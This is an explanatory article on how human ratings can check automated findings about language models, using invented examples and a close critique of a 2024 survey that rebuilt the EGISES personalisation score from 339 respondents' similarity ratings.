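# Using human raters to check automated findings about language models

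## What a human check of an automated finding tests

Language models are programs that write text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. Researchers who study how these models behave usually collect more text than they can read, so they have a computer score it and then compare the average scores. An automated finding is a claim about a model's behaviour based on such scores, such as that its summaries get worse when the prompt gets longer.

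Automatic scores can mislead, so some researchers also ask people to judge part of the same text. In *Are Large Language Models In-Context Personalized Summarizers?*, Patel, Patel and colleagues (2024) did this with a survey of 339 respondents, after an automatic score suggested that richer prompts made many models worse at tailoring summaries to their readers. "Human evaluation" covers several different tests, though, and a finding can pass one and fail another.

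### An invented example

Suppose a researcher has one model summarise 40 news articles under each of two prompts. Prompt A asks for a three-sentence summary. Prompt B asks for the same thing and adds a description of the intended reader and two sample summaries. A program passes a model's summary if it shares enough words with a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same article. Under prompt A, 30 of the 40 summaries pass. Under prompt B, 22 do. The researcher concludes that richer prompts make this model's summaries worse.

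That finding has four parts, and each can go wrong separately.

The **outputs** are the 80 summaries. They are a sample in two ways, because the model could have written other summaries and the researcher could have picked other articles.

The **scorer** is whatever turns a text into a score. Here it is a word-overlap formula with a cut-off. In other studies it is a rule that matches answers against a key, or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade texts or pick the better of two.

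The **comparison** sets the scores from one condition, or setting under study, against the scores from another. Here the conditions are prompt A and prompt B. The gap of eight summaries is meaningful only if the prompts differ in the way the claim describes. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) discusses a study whose prompts did not. The study asked models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and one prompt allowed hypothetical answers, so an invented detail could comply with that prompt and still count as an unsupported claim. Better scoring would not fix this. Similarly, if the two sample summaries in prompt B are each one sentence long, the model may copy their length, and the gap would then reflect length more than richness.

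The **claim in words** is the sentence the researcher publishes, and it is much broader than the gap. "Worse" could refer to accuracy, readability or usefulness to a particular reader, while the program counts shared words. "Richer prompts" covers any number of prompts that the researcher never tried. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a similar ladder from the social sciences. They separate a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They keep the definition apart from the instrument partly so that people without technical training can argue about whether the definition captures what matters. The researcher in the example went from "worse" to word overlap without writing a definition, so people can only argue about the program.

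### How the finding can be false

The most obvious risk is sampling noise in the outputs. Suppose both prompts produce a passing summary for 17 articles, neither does for 5, only prompt A does for 13, and only prompt B does for 5. The finding then depends on the 18 articles where only one prompt passes, which split 13 to 5. If a coin toss decided each of those 18, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten.

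Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of this noise. First, a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. Second, the result depends on which questions were chosen. Rerunning the same 40 articles does not reduce this second kind of noise, because a different 40 might have suited prompt B better. Wang also recommends comparing conditions on the same items, as the example does, so that a hard article lowers the scores of both conditions instead of only one.

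A second possibility is that the scorer makes more mistakes in one condition than in the other. For example, the sample summaries in prompt B might lead the model to use looser wording, so that it writes "the central bank" where the reference has "the Fed". The scorer would then fail good summaries, mostly under B. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output or score when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter, or should help. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies to rigid scorers of this kind.

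LLM judges can favour longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described this verbosity bias, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) still finds such a bias, though its pattern varies between model families. If prompt B produced longer summaries, a judge with this bias would score B too highly and could hide a real decline. Errors that affect both conditions equally are less dangerous. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains that a judge that is equally accurate on both conditions only rescales the gap between them, whereas uneven accuracy can reverse its direction.

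Third, the finding can be false because the score does not measure what the claim is about. The program in the example may count shared words correctly and still not show whether a summary is good. The missing property is usually called construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to LLM judges through two requirements. The verdict should stay the same after an edit that does not affect the relevant quality, and it should change after a small edit that does. Word overlap does poorly on both requirements. Rewriting "voters rejected the plan" as "the plan failed at the polls" lowers the count by several words, even though the meaning is the same. The count drops by only one word if "rejected" is replaced with "approved",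 which makes the summary false.

We cannot always tell which of these last two faults a study has. Whether the program "makes a mistake" when it fails a good summary depends on what we take it to measure. A study can also have both faults. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes such a case in Rodrigues's own earlier work on teams of AI agents, which are language models that work on a shared task and exchange messages. An LLM judge flagged every statement that contradicted a known fact, including sentences in which one agent only reported a teammate's error. Agents that read all of each other's messages had more errors to report, so their score got worse whether or not they believed any of them. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that the false facts were spreading.

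### Three questions for raters

A rater is a person who judges texts in a study, and an item is one thing the rater judges, usually a single output or a pair of texts. With the 80 summaries, the researcher can use raters to study three different questions.

A human check can test whether an automated scorer is right on single items. If the scorer judges summaries, for example, raters read each summary next to its article and decide whether it is acceptable, without seeing the scorer's decision. The researcher then counts how often the two match. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, because people misread things too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a researcher treats fallible human labels as the truth, the scorer's apparent error rates also reflect the humans' errors.

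**Does the effect reappear when people supply the scores?** The researcher recomputes the gap between A and B from the human ratings alone and checks whether it resembles the gap in the program's scores. The raters and the program don't have to agree on any given summary. Patel and colleagues' survey is a check of this type.

Raters see unlabelled summaries from prompts A and B, and either try to tell them apart or say which they prefer. These tasks test different things, because readers might easily recognise prompt B's summaries, say by their looser style, and not care which they got. Work on audio separates the two more carefully than most work on text. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) studied software that removes noise from speech recordings. To test whether listeners could hear a difference, they played three clips, two of them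 identical, and asked which was the odd one out, so a listener who guessed would be right one time in three. To test preference, they played two clips and asked which one the listener would choose for everyday listening, allowing "no preference" as an answer.

In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) ask how far apart two translation systems must be on an automatic score before people notice a difference. They check whether human scores put the same system ahead as the automatic score does. This is closer to testing whether the effect reappears in the human scores than whether people notice it, since no rater has to perceive a difference between two particular translations. What the raters did is a better guide to what such a study tests than the verb in its abstract.

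### How the answers can diverge

Suppose the raters accept 30 summaries under prompt A, the same 30 that the program passed. Under prompt B they also accept 30, made up of the 22 that the program passed and 8 that it failed because of their unusual wording. The program and the raters agree on 72 of the 80 summaries, or 90 per cent, but the raters' judgements show no gap between the prompts. The program's eight mistakes all fell on prompt B and produced the entire gap it had found. In this example, item-level agreement (the match between human and automatic judgements on single items) is high, but effect-level agreement (the match on the difference between conditions) is missing. This is the core of Crayton's argument against validating a scorer with one overall accuracy figure. Crayton's own reference labels come from language models, so the study is more an argument about human checks than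 an example of one.

Suppose instead that the program is wrong about 12 summaries under each prompt. In both groups, it passes 6 that the raters reject and fails 6 that they accept. Agreement drops to 56 of 80 summaries, or 70 per cent, which is too low to trust the program's judgment of an individual summary. But the mistakes cancel within each group, so the raters' totals are 30 and 22, and the gap of eight remains.

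Whether readers notice a difference is a separate question from both. Suppose the raters' totals are still 30 and 22, and the rejected summaries all leave out a figure that is central to the article. Raters who have the article catch the omission. Readers who see only the two summaries side by side find both fluent and choose B about as often as A. Their choices don't count against the finding if it is worded as "Prompt B makes the model omit key facts more often", but they do if it is worded as "Readers will find the summaries worse", at least for readers who never open the article.

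Human scores tend to vary more than automatic ones, and *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that people may fail to establish a difference that an automatic score picks up. If a handful of readers compare 40 pairs and show no clear preference, the panel may just have been too small to detect a difference.

### Preference rankings and reruns

People also judge model outputs to rank models. This resembles a human check, but there is no earlier automated claim for the judgments to contradict. On LMArena, a public website, users see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one, and the votes feed a leaderboard meant to show which models people prefer. The same votes can serve as a check if someone compares them with automatic verdicts on the same pairs of answers, as Han and Kim (2026) did with several LLM judges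 in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*.

Rerunning the automatic experiment can reveal a problem that raters cannot. If the model happened to write an unusually poor batch of summaries under prompt B, careful raters who read that batch will confirm that it is poor, but they cannot know that the next batch would have been fine. Generating new summaries can show that, and using more articles helps further. However, a rerun does not correct for a faulty scorer. A program that fails good summaries for saying "the central bank" will fail them again, and scoring 4,000 articles instead of 40 would only make the false gap look more certain.

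Replacing the scorer is a somewhat stronger check. Han and Kim note that researchers without human labels often recheck a conclusion with an LLM judge from another company. This can reveal that a result depends on one judge's quirks. It cannot reveal a bias that both judges share, such as a preference for long answers, because the verdicts alone don't show whether the judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias. For the researcher with the 40 articles, it probably makes sense to generate new summaries first, see whether the gap holds, and only then pay people to read them.

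## A survey that rebuilt an automatic score from human ratings

In their survey, Patel and colleagues asked 339 people how similar certain pairs of short texts were, not whether richer prompts make personalised summaries worse. They then put the answers into the formula behind their automatic score and checked whether that score still got worse under richer prompts.

Patel and colleagues presented the study in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It covers 17 models from 2023, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so its findings about models are now out of date. The check is still useful to study because the paper describes enough of the design for readers to work out what the human ratings could have contradicted.

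### The headlines and the prompts

The "summaries" in this study are headlines from PENS, a Microsoft dataset built with the help of 103 college students who were native English speakers. Each student picked at least 50 interesting items from 1,000 news headlines, and these choices stand in for a reading history. Each student also wrote headlines for 200 other articles without seeing the original headlines. On average, four students wrote a headline for each article, and professional editors removed headlines that were inaccurate or far too long or short.

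A student's own headline is the reference summary for that student. A model given the student's reading preferences, or two of the student's headlines for other articles, should be able to write something close to it.

Patel and colleagues gave the models this information in six prompt formats. A plain prompt describes one user. A contrastive prompt describes two users side by side so that the model can detect how they differ. Either kind can contain reading histories, two example articles with the users' own headlines, or both. Researchers call an example in a prompt a "shot", so the contrastive prompt with histories but no examples is called C-0-shot. The whole set of comparisons between formats is called iCOPERNICUS.

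All six formats had the same budget of 3,700 tokens (words or pieces of words). C-0-shot allowed 1,000 tokens for each user's history and 1,700 for the article that needed a headline. The richest format, with two histories and two examples, allowed 850 for each history, 450 for each example and 1,100 for the article. The researchers cut off whatever did not fit. Because the budget was the same, total prompt length can't explain a difference in scores, but a richer prompt has more kinds of information and less of each.

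The cuts probably affected the examples most. The median article in the sample had 493 tokens, so if the example articles were typical, more than half of them were incomplete in the richest format. Only a little over a tenth of articles exceeded the 1,100 tokens available for the article that needed a headline. Patel and colleagues argue that article length doesn't explain the results, since shorter articles should be easier to summarise and several models still did worse with them. That argument applies better to articles that are short to begin with than to articles with the end missing, although news stories usually put the main facts first.

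### How EGISES works

Rahul Vansh and colleagues proposed the automatic score, EGISES, in 2023. It is based on the idea that a personalising model's headlines for two readers of the same article should differ about as much as the headlines those readers want.

To apply this, a researcher needs a measure of how far apart two texts are. Patel and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in the two texts. It ranges from 0, when the texts use the same words in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no words in common. Like word overlap, it can give a close paraphrase a large distance.

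In an invented example, three users each write a headline for an article about a city closing a bridge for repairs, and the model also writes one for each user. Ana and Chloe drive across the bridge and want to know about the detour. Ben follows the city's budget and wants to know the cost.

| Pair of users | Distance between their own headlines | Distance between the model's headlines | Smaller distance ÷ larger distance |
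|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

The three ratios average 0.77. EGISES is 1 minus this average, or 0.23, so lower is better. A model that gives everybody the same headline gets ratios of 0 and a score of 1. A model also scores worse when its headlines differ too much. If its headlines for Ana and Chloe were 0.4 apart instead of 0.2, their ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5.

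This simplified version leaves out the distance from each headline to the article. For each user, the full formula divides the distance to every other user's headline by the distance to the article, raises *e* to each result, and scales the results into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each distance by its weight before taking the ratio.

Suppose all six headlines are 0.8 from the article. Ana's own headline is 0.6 from Ben's and 0.2 from Chloe's, which gives shares of 62 and 38 per cent and weighted distances of 0.373 and 0.076. The model's headline for Ana is 0.3 from its headline for Ben and 0.2 from its headline for Chloe, which gives weighted distances of 0.159 and 0.094. Ana's ratios are now 0.43 and 0.81, with an average of 0.62. The same steps give 0.67 for Ben and 0.84 for Chloe, so the full score is 0.29. The ratio for Ana and Chloe is below 1, even though their headlines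 are 0.2 apart in both sets, because the shares also depend on Ben's headline.

This calculation leaves out the pairs that match each user with themselves, which the printed formula includes. Such a pair always has a ratio of 1 and would make every model look better. The published scores suggest that the researchers also left these pairs out. Some older summarisers score around 0.9, but with about four users per article, the self-pairs would keep every score at or below 0.75.

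EGISES does not measure whether a summary suits its reader. Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024), three of whom also co-wrote the iCOPERNICUS study, raised this objection in *PerSEval*. They imagine two readers of a news article about a war, one who follows civilian suffering and another who follows the fighting. A model writes about the prime minister for one and about protests for the other. The two summaries may differ by the right amount and still be useless to both readers. *PerSEval* also proves more generally that a model's accuracy can change while its EGISES score stays the same. It concludes that EGISES measures responsiveness to differences between readers, which is necessary but not sufficient for a personalised summariser, and proposes a version that penalises inaccuracy.

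Researchers have kept using the idea. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) and *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026) both describe the calculation, and the 2026 paper pairs it with the accuracy penalty.

### When more information gave a worse score

A model that uses information about its readers well should get a lower EGISES score when the prompt contains more of that information. Patel and colleagues call the opposite result a "less is more" paradox and number the cases PX-1 to PX-5. The table shows the comparisons behind their published results.

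| Paradox | Starting prompt | Prompt that should do better | Models that did not improve, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX-1 | One user's history | One user's examples | 7 |
| PX-2 | One user's history | One user's history and examples | 7 |
| PX-3 | One user's history | Two users' histories | 8 |
| PX-4 | One user's examples | Two users' examples | 11 |
| PX-5 | Two users' histories (C-0-shot) | Two users' histories and examples | 14 |

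All of the 17 models except Orca 2 7B and Zephyr 7B β showed at least one paradox. A model can pass these tests without being good at personalising, since it only has to improve on its own starting point. Orca 2 7B passed all five, but with one user's history its score was 0.440, the second worst of the 17. Tulu V2 DPO 7B had the best score in the study, 0.325, and showed all five paradoxes.

The changes are mostly small. The abstract gives a drop of 1.6 to 3.6 per cent, but these figures are differences in score multiplied by 100. Each is an average over the models that showed a given paradox. For PX-5, the average increase was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models without instruction training, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, account for almost half of the total increase. The average for the other twelve models is about 0.010.

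It's hard to know how much of a 0.010 change is noise, because the models picked their words partly at random and the paper gives one score per model and format, without a margin of error. Patel and colleagues got almost the same results when they varied the setting that controls this randomness. That is reassuring, but it doesn't replace the repeated runs that Wang recommends.

Another problem with PX-5 is that the paper uses two versions of it. Patel and colleagues first define it as a comparison between a plain prompt, which covers one user, and a contrastive prompt, which covers two. Both prompts include history and examples. In the results, they compare that contrastive prompt with C-0-shot instead. Recomputing the comparison from the published scores confirms this for all 17 models. By the original definition, only 8 models got worse and 9 improved.

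The change affects what PX-5 means. Patel and colleagues discuss PX-5 under the heading "Contrast can be confusing", but C-0-shot already contains the contrast between two users. So the 14 models failed to benefit from the added examples, along with the shorter histories and articles that made room for them. In their framework, Patel and colleagues give this comparison a separate name, the contrastive form of PX-1-h, and classify it under the question of whether examples help.

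Patel and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the models. In one of their examples, Stable Beluga 7B adds irrelevant information to a headline, which they attribute to the model mixing up topics from the two users' reading histories. They did not separately test this interpretation of the scores.

More recent work makes it plausible that less information can be enough if it is well chosen. *PerDucer* (Chatterjee, Batha and colleagues, 2026) reports that short key phrases can make existing summarisers personalise without retraining. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of the history's text, filtered for relevance, worked as well as the full history. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reports that the best amount of user information depends on the request, and that some requests are best handled with none. These results concern different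 models and methods, so they can't confirm the 2024 scores, but they make "less is more" seem less paradoxical.

### Replacing one user with a random one

Before surveying people, Patel and colleagues ran an automatic check on three models. In the contrastive prompts, they replaced the second user's history or headlines with material from random users and articles. If the scores had stayed the same or improved, the contrastive tests would have been no more informative than tests with random profiles.

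The scores got worse, rising by about 0.02 with two histories, by 0.015 to 0.022 with histories and examples, and by only 0.003 to 0.006 with examples alone. Patel and colleagues interpreted these increases as worsening paradoxes, and therefore as evidence that the paradoxes exist.

That reading goes too far. Two of the three models, Llama 2 13B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, had no PX-3 or PX-4 that could get worse. A model that used profiles perfectly would also score worse here, because it would write for the random user while the formula still used the real user's reference headline. The check shows that the models respond to the second profile, at least when it includes a history, but not why adding correct information made their scores worse.

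The much smaller effect of random headlines also has more than one possible explanation. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models can detect irrelevant example headlines. The result would be the same if the models simply made little use of the examples.

*Less Is Personal* replaces a user's records with records from other people that match them in content. This is a closer comparison than random replacement, which changes both the topic and the person and so can't separate their effects. If the matched records help as much as the user's own, the benefit came from having a relevant example, and the model may have learned nothing about that particular user.

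### What the 339 respondents did

The survey used the same three models, which Patel and colleagues chose as a worst, an average and a best case. Tulu V2 DPO 7B showed all five paradoxes, Llama 2 13B Chat showed three, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, the best case, showed only PX-5, although two other models showed none. Because all three models showed PX-5, the survey included no case in which the automatic scores predicted that adding examples to the histories would help.

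The researchers sampled articles for which at least three users had written headlines, and chose three of those users for each article, giving three possible pairs of users. Each respondent got one article and one pair of users, and rated ten pairs of texts.

The first pair consisted of the two users' own headlines. The other nine came from the three models, each with three contrastive prompts, always in this order:

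1. Llama 2 13B Chat with histories (C-0-shot), with examples, and with both.
2. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 with the same three prompts.
3. Tulu V2 DPO 7B with the same three prompts.

Every respondent saw a model's C-0-shot headlines before its headlines from the richer prompts, so any change in how people rated as they went through the form could look like an effect of the prompt.

Respondents rated the similarity of each pair of texts from 1 ("almost different") to 6 ("almost same"). The form presented the texts as ordinary sentences. Respondents did not know that they were reading summaries, or that people had written the first pair and models the rest, so they had no obvious way to favour a model or a prompt. The form did not let them report that a headline was wrong, dull or meant for somebody else.

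The texts in the paper's sample form have no capitals or punctuation and few small words, as in "concern raised mt washington sidewalk closed firework". Apparently the researchers had processed the headlines before showing them. People who see little more than content words may judge similarity by the words that two texts share, and Jensen-Shannon divergence does much the same. If the whole survey used texts like these, the human ratings were less independent of the automatic score than ratings of normal headlines would have been.

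The survey produced 339 responses on 113 articles, or 3,390 ratings. The respondents were 262 men and 77 women, all volunteers. The paper describes them as graduate students in one place and as a mix of undergraduates and graduates in another. Their fields of study ranged from computer science to the humanities.

### From ratings back to EGISES

Patel and colleagues used the ratings to calculate a human version of EGISES for each of the three models under each of the three prompts. They don't explain how they turned a similarity rating into a distance. A natural way would be to subtract the rating from 6 and divide by 5, so that "almost same" becomes 0 and "almost different" becomes 1.

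Suppose a respondent rates the two users' own headlines 3, a distance of 0.6. They rate a model's C-0-shot headlines 4 (0.4) and its headlines from the richest prompt 5 (0.2). Without the weights, the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and the score worsens from 0.33 to 0.67. This response therefore counts in favour of PX-5, although the respondent knows nothing about prompts and has not said which headlines are better.

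The survey can't quite show how far people agree with the design of EGISES "at a cognitive level", which is the aim Patel and colleagues describe. Respondents supplied some of the distances that went into the researchers' formula, but nobody asked them whether a ratio of two distances is a sensible measure of personalisation. Any flaw in the formula is therefore also in the human version. For instance, if a model swapped the headlines it wrote for two users, the similarity rating for that pair would be the same.

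The human ratings replaced only the distances between headlines. For the distances between headlines and articles, the researchers kept Jensen-Shannon divergence, because it wasn't practical to have respondents read whole articles. Those distances affect the weights, so the human score can change between two prompts even if every rating stays the same.

In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, suppose the model's headlines borrow more words from the article, so their distance to it falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If all other distances stay the same, the score improves from 0.288 to 0.271. A shift of 0.2 may be larger than the real prompts produced, but the resulting change of about 0.018 is slightly larger than any of the automatic PX-5 effects for the three surveyed models, so the automatic part of the human score isn't negligible.

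The rating of the opening pair, the two users' own headlines, matters more than the others because it is used in the calculation for all nine model pairs. A one-point change in it can reverse the result for a response. Suppose a respondent gives the users' own headlines a 4, the C-0-shot headlines a 4 and the richer prompt's headlines a 3. The distances are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so C-0-shot matches the users perfectly and the richer prompt does worse. If the respondent had given the users' own headlines a 3, the richer prompt would have matched perfectly and C-0-shot would have done worse. Over 339 responses, random slips should partly cancel, but a tendency to rate the opening pair too high or too low would not.

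### Where people and the automatic score agreed

The survey contained no plain prompts, so it tested PX-5 in the C-0-shot version rather than the original. It also tested what Patel and colleagues call PX-6, which compares C-0-shot with the contrastive prompt with examples alone. In PX-6, examples replace the histories, so the second prompt has different information, not just more.

This table gives the automatic scores, where lower is better. The last two columns show whether the score based on human ratings changed in the same direction.

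| Model | Histories (C-0-shot) | Examples | Histories and examples | PX-5: human version | PX-6: human version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.341 | 0.365 | 0.357 | Agrees: worse | Agrees: worse |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.359 | 0.339 | 0.369 | Disagrees: better | Agrees: better |
| Tulu V2 DPO 7B | 0.338 | 0.355 | 0.348 | Agrees: worse | Agrees: worse |

For PX-5, the human version agreed with the automatic score on two of the three models, but not on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Adding examples to the histories worsened that model's automatic score by 0.010 but improved its human score by 0.014. The paper gives no figures for the other changes in human scores, so readers can't tell whether the two agreements were clear or narrow, or whether the human effects were as large as the automatic ones. Patel and colleagues state that the results are significant at p < 0.01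 but don't name the test.

For PX-6, the paper reports that human ratings matched the automatic score on all three models. It marks Mistral with a tick, which elsewhere in the paper means that a paradox exists, but the automatic scores show no PX-6 for Mistral, whose score improved from 0.359 to 0.339. The caption defines ticks in this table as human agreement, and the main text reports the effect only "in the other models", so the tick most likely means that the human ratings also showed no paradox for Mistral. This result is useful because it is the only one of the six comparisons in which the automatic score predicted an improvement.

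On this reading, the human and automatic scores moved in the same direction in five of the six comparisons. The comparisons share respondents, articles and ratings, so they are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be. All six start from C-0-shot and concern the use of examples in a prompt about two users. They give some support to the finding that examples did not help Llama 2 13B Chat and Tulu V2 DPO 7B in such prompts, but none to the broader claim that contrast between users confuses models. By the original definition of PX-5, both models improved when the prompt described a second user, Llama from 0.383 to 0.357 and Tulu from 0.356 to 0.348.

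All of this agreement is at the level of effects. Patel and colleagues could have calculated the automatic distance for each of their 3,390 human-rated pairs of texts and compared it with the rating, but they do not report doing so. They chose the Jensen-Shannon version of EGISES because Vansh and colleagues had found that it matched human judgement well, but later evidence is weaker. In a related survey on ten older summarisers, Dasgupta and colleagues compared the Jensen-Shannon version of their extended score with its human counterpart and found a correlation of 0.43 between the scores and only 0.11 between their rankings of the summarisers.

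The paper also reports no inter-rater agreement, probably because only one person rated each combination of article and user pair. The survey covered 113 articles with three pairs of users for each, which makes 339 combinations, and it received 339 responses. If each combination got one response, no two people rated the same texts, so agreement cannot be calculated.

Using one respondent per combination let the researchers cover more articles with the same number of people. The design also protects against some differences between respondents, because the same person rated a model's C-0-shot headlines, its headlines from the richer prompts, and the users' own headlines. Someone who finds most sentences similar will tend to do so throughout the form. But when the human version of the score differed from the automatic one for Mistral, the researchers had no second set of ratings to check whether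 other raters would have produced the same difference.

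## What raters are asked about a pair of texts

Patel and colleagues asked their respondents only how similar two texts were. Researchers can also ask which text is better, how good each one is separately, or whether either matches a reference summary. The answers to these questions support different claims, and the same careful rater can give answers that seem to conflict.

### One pair of headlines, four answers

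Take the article about the bridge again. Ana, who drives across it, wrote "Harbour Bridge shuts Monday, drivers sent to Mill Road". Under prompt A, a model writes for her "Harbour Bridge closes Monday for six months of repairs". Under prompt B, it writes "Harbour Bridge to close on Monday for six months of repairs, with traffic detoured". A rater might answer like this:

| Question | Answer | Claim it can support |
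|---|---|---|
| How similar are the two headlines, from 1 to 6? | 5 | The change of prompt made little difference to the text |
| Which is better? | Prompt A's, because it is shorter | Readers would choose prompt A's headline |
| How good is each, from 1 to 5? | 4 and 4, a difference of 0 | Both headlines are good |
| Does either match Ana's own headline? | Prompt B's comes closer, because it mentions the detour | Prompt B came closer to what Ana wanted |

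Raters can score how similar two texts are without choosing between them. Similarity ratings suit claims about how much a model's output changes, for example when someone rewords the prompt. The instructions should specify what kind of similarity matters, because two headlines can share nearly all their words and still contradict each other.

A preference shows which text a rater would pick, but not whether either text is good. If two headlines both give the wrong day, a rater can still prefer one. Unless the instructions define "better", raters choose their own criteria, and one rater may favor brevity while another favors detail.

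Separate scores can show that both headlines are bad. But they are less sensitive to small differences, since a rater using a five-point scale may give a 4 to both a good headline and a slightly better one. Subtracting one score from the other also assumes that the rater applied the same standard to both, and that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

How useful it is to compare a text with a reference depends on who wrote the reference. A headline Ana wrote is good evidence of what Ana wanted. For an ordinary news summary, the reference is one of many acceptable versions, so a rater who looks for a match may mark down a good summary that takes a different approach.

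### The same raters in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether subtracting one text's score from another's gives the same preference as asking raters to choose between the two. They used 720 items from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies from a language model. The 33 raters, who took part through a graduate computer science course, scored each reply from 1 to 5. At a different time, and with the items in a new order, the same people saw both replies together and chose A, B or neither. Two people rated each item.

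In 60 per cent of cases, comparing a rater's scores for the two replies gave the same result as the rater's stated preference. In another 28 per cent, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. In the remaining 12 per cent, the rater chose the reply they had scored lower.

For comparison, two different raters gave the same answer 59 per cent of the time when they stated preferences, and 54 per cent of the time when the researchers subtracted each rater's score for one text from their score for the other. So changing the format altered the answers about as much as changing the rater did. Only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided raters in one format also did so in the other.

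Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. That's plausible, but no rater answered in the same format twice, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so raters could use one criterion for single replies and another for pairs.

The study found no evidence that preferences are more reliable than scores, although researchers often assume they are. Replies labelled A did better overall in both formats. They won 43 per cent of the choices, against 37 per cent for B, and received the top score 23 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for B. When checking a difference between two prompts, either format may therefore show the same overall effect, even if a rater's answer about a single pair in one format poorly predicts their answer in the other.

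### A preference study of revised summaries

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the preference format to test a system that revises its own summaries. A language model writes a summary, LLM judges score it, and the model rewrites it if any score is too low. The researchers took 30 documents each from collections of news articles, scientific papers and patents. Raters saw each document with the original and revised summaries, in random order and without identifying labels. They chose the better summary or marked the two as equal on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and had to justify each decision in writing.

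Raters preferred the revised summary overall in 89 per cent of cases. They preferred it for coverage in 97 per cent of cases, for accuracy in 62 per cent and for clarity in only 46 per cent. These results support the claim that people prefer the revised summaries overall, probably because they contain more of the important information, but don't support the claim that revision makes summaries clearer.

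Even the 46 per cent is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't separate ties from choices of the original. The other 54 per cent may all have found the original clearer, or, for example, 40 per cent may have seen no difference and 14 per cent preferred the original. The paper is also inconsistent about who made the choices, describing three graduate students in its method but mentioning 29 evaluators in its results.

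Preferences don't show the size of an improvement either. Nguyen and colleagues also report scores from 1 to 5, apparently from the LLM judges, for summaries before and after revision. The average score over all summaries in each collection rose by at most 0.5 per cent. The two results are compatible because most summaries already had high scores and the system only rewrites those that fall short, but a reader who saw only the 89 per cent might expect a much larger change in the typical summary.

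### How choices become scores

With two conditions, a researcher can report how often each one won, but with more conditions, it helps to put them all on one scale. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to do this in 1927. He assumed that each thing a person judges makes an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression. Under this assumption, the average impressions of two texts are equal if each wins half the time, and far apart compared with this variation if one wins almost every time.

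Thurstone's model uses the bell-shaped normal distribution for the variation. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952, which Ernst Zermelo had already introduced in 1929, uses a slightly different curve and has a simpler formula. Each condition has a positive number called its strength. If prompts A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

P(A wins against B) = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose raters compare summaries from three prompts, A, B and C, with 60 comparisons for each pair. A beats B by 40 to 20, B beats C by 40 to 20, and A beats C by 48 to 12. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly. The formula gives A a 4 ÷ 6 chance of beating B, or two-thirds, and a 4 ÷ 5 chance of beating C, or 80 per cent.

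Real results rarely fit so neatly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which applies the model to research proposals, gives a standard procedure:

1. Give every condition the same strength.
2. For each opponent of a condition, divide the number of comparisons between the two by the sum of their current strengths. Add up the results.
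3. Divide the condition's total wins by that sum to get its new strength.
4. Rescale the strengths so that they add up to 1, and repeat until they stop changing.

In the example, A has 88 wins, B has 60 and C has 32. The first round gives strengths of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Further rounds move them towards 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1.

Only the ratios between strengths matter. Strengths of 400, 200 and 100 would predict the same choices as strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so a high strength shows only that raters preferred a prompt's summaries to the others in the study, not that the summaries are acceptable.

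The model can also estimate ratios for pairs that nobody compared. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still imply a ratio of 4 to 1 between them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the conditions. Researchers use the same method to rank language models from people's votes, because they can't collect enough votes on every possible pair.

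### Ties and forced choices

The basic model does not allow for ties. Researchers can avoid them with a forced choice, in which raters must pick one text even if they see no difference. Otherwise, researchers commonly count each tie as half a win for each text. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) instead favours models that include ties explicitly, such as the one Roger Davidson published in 1970.

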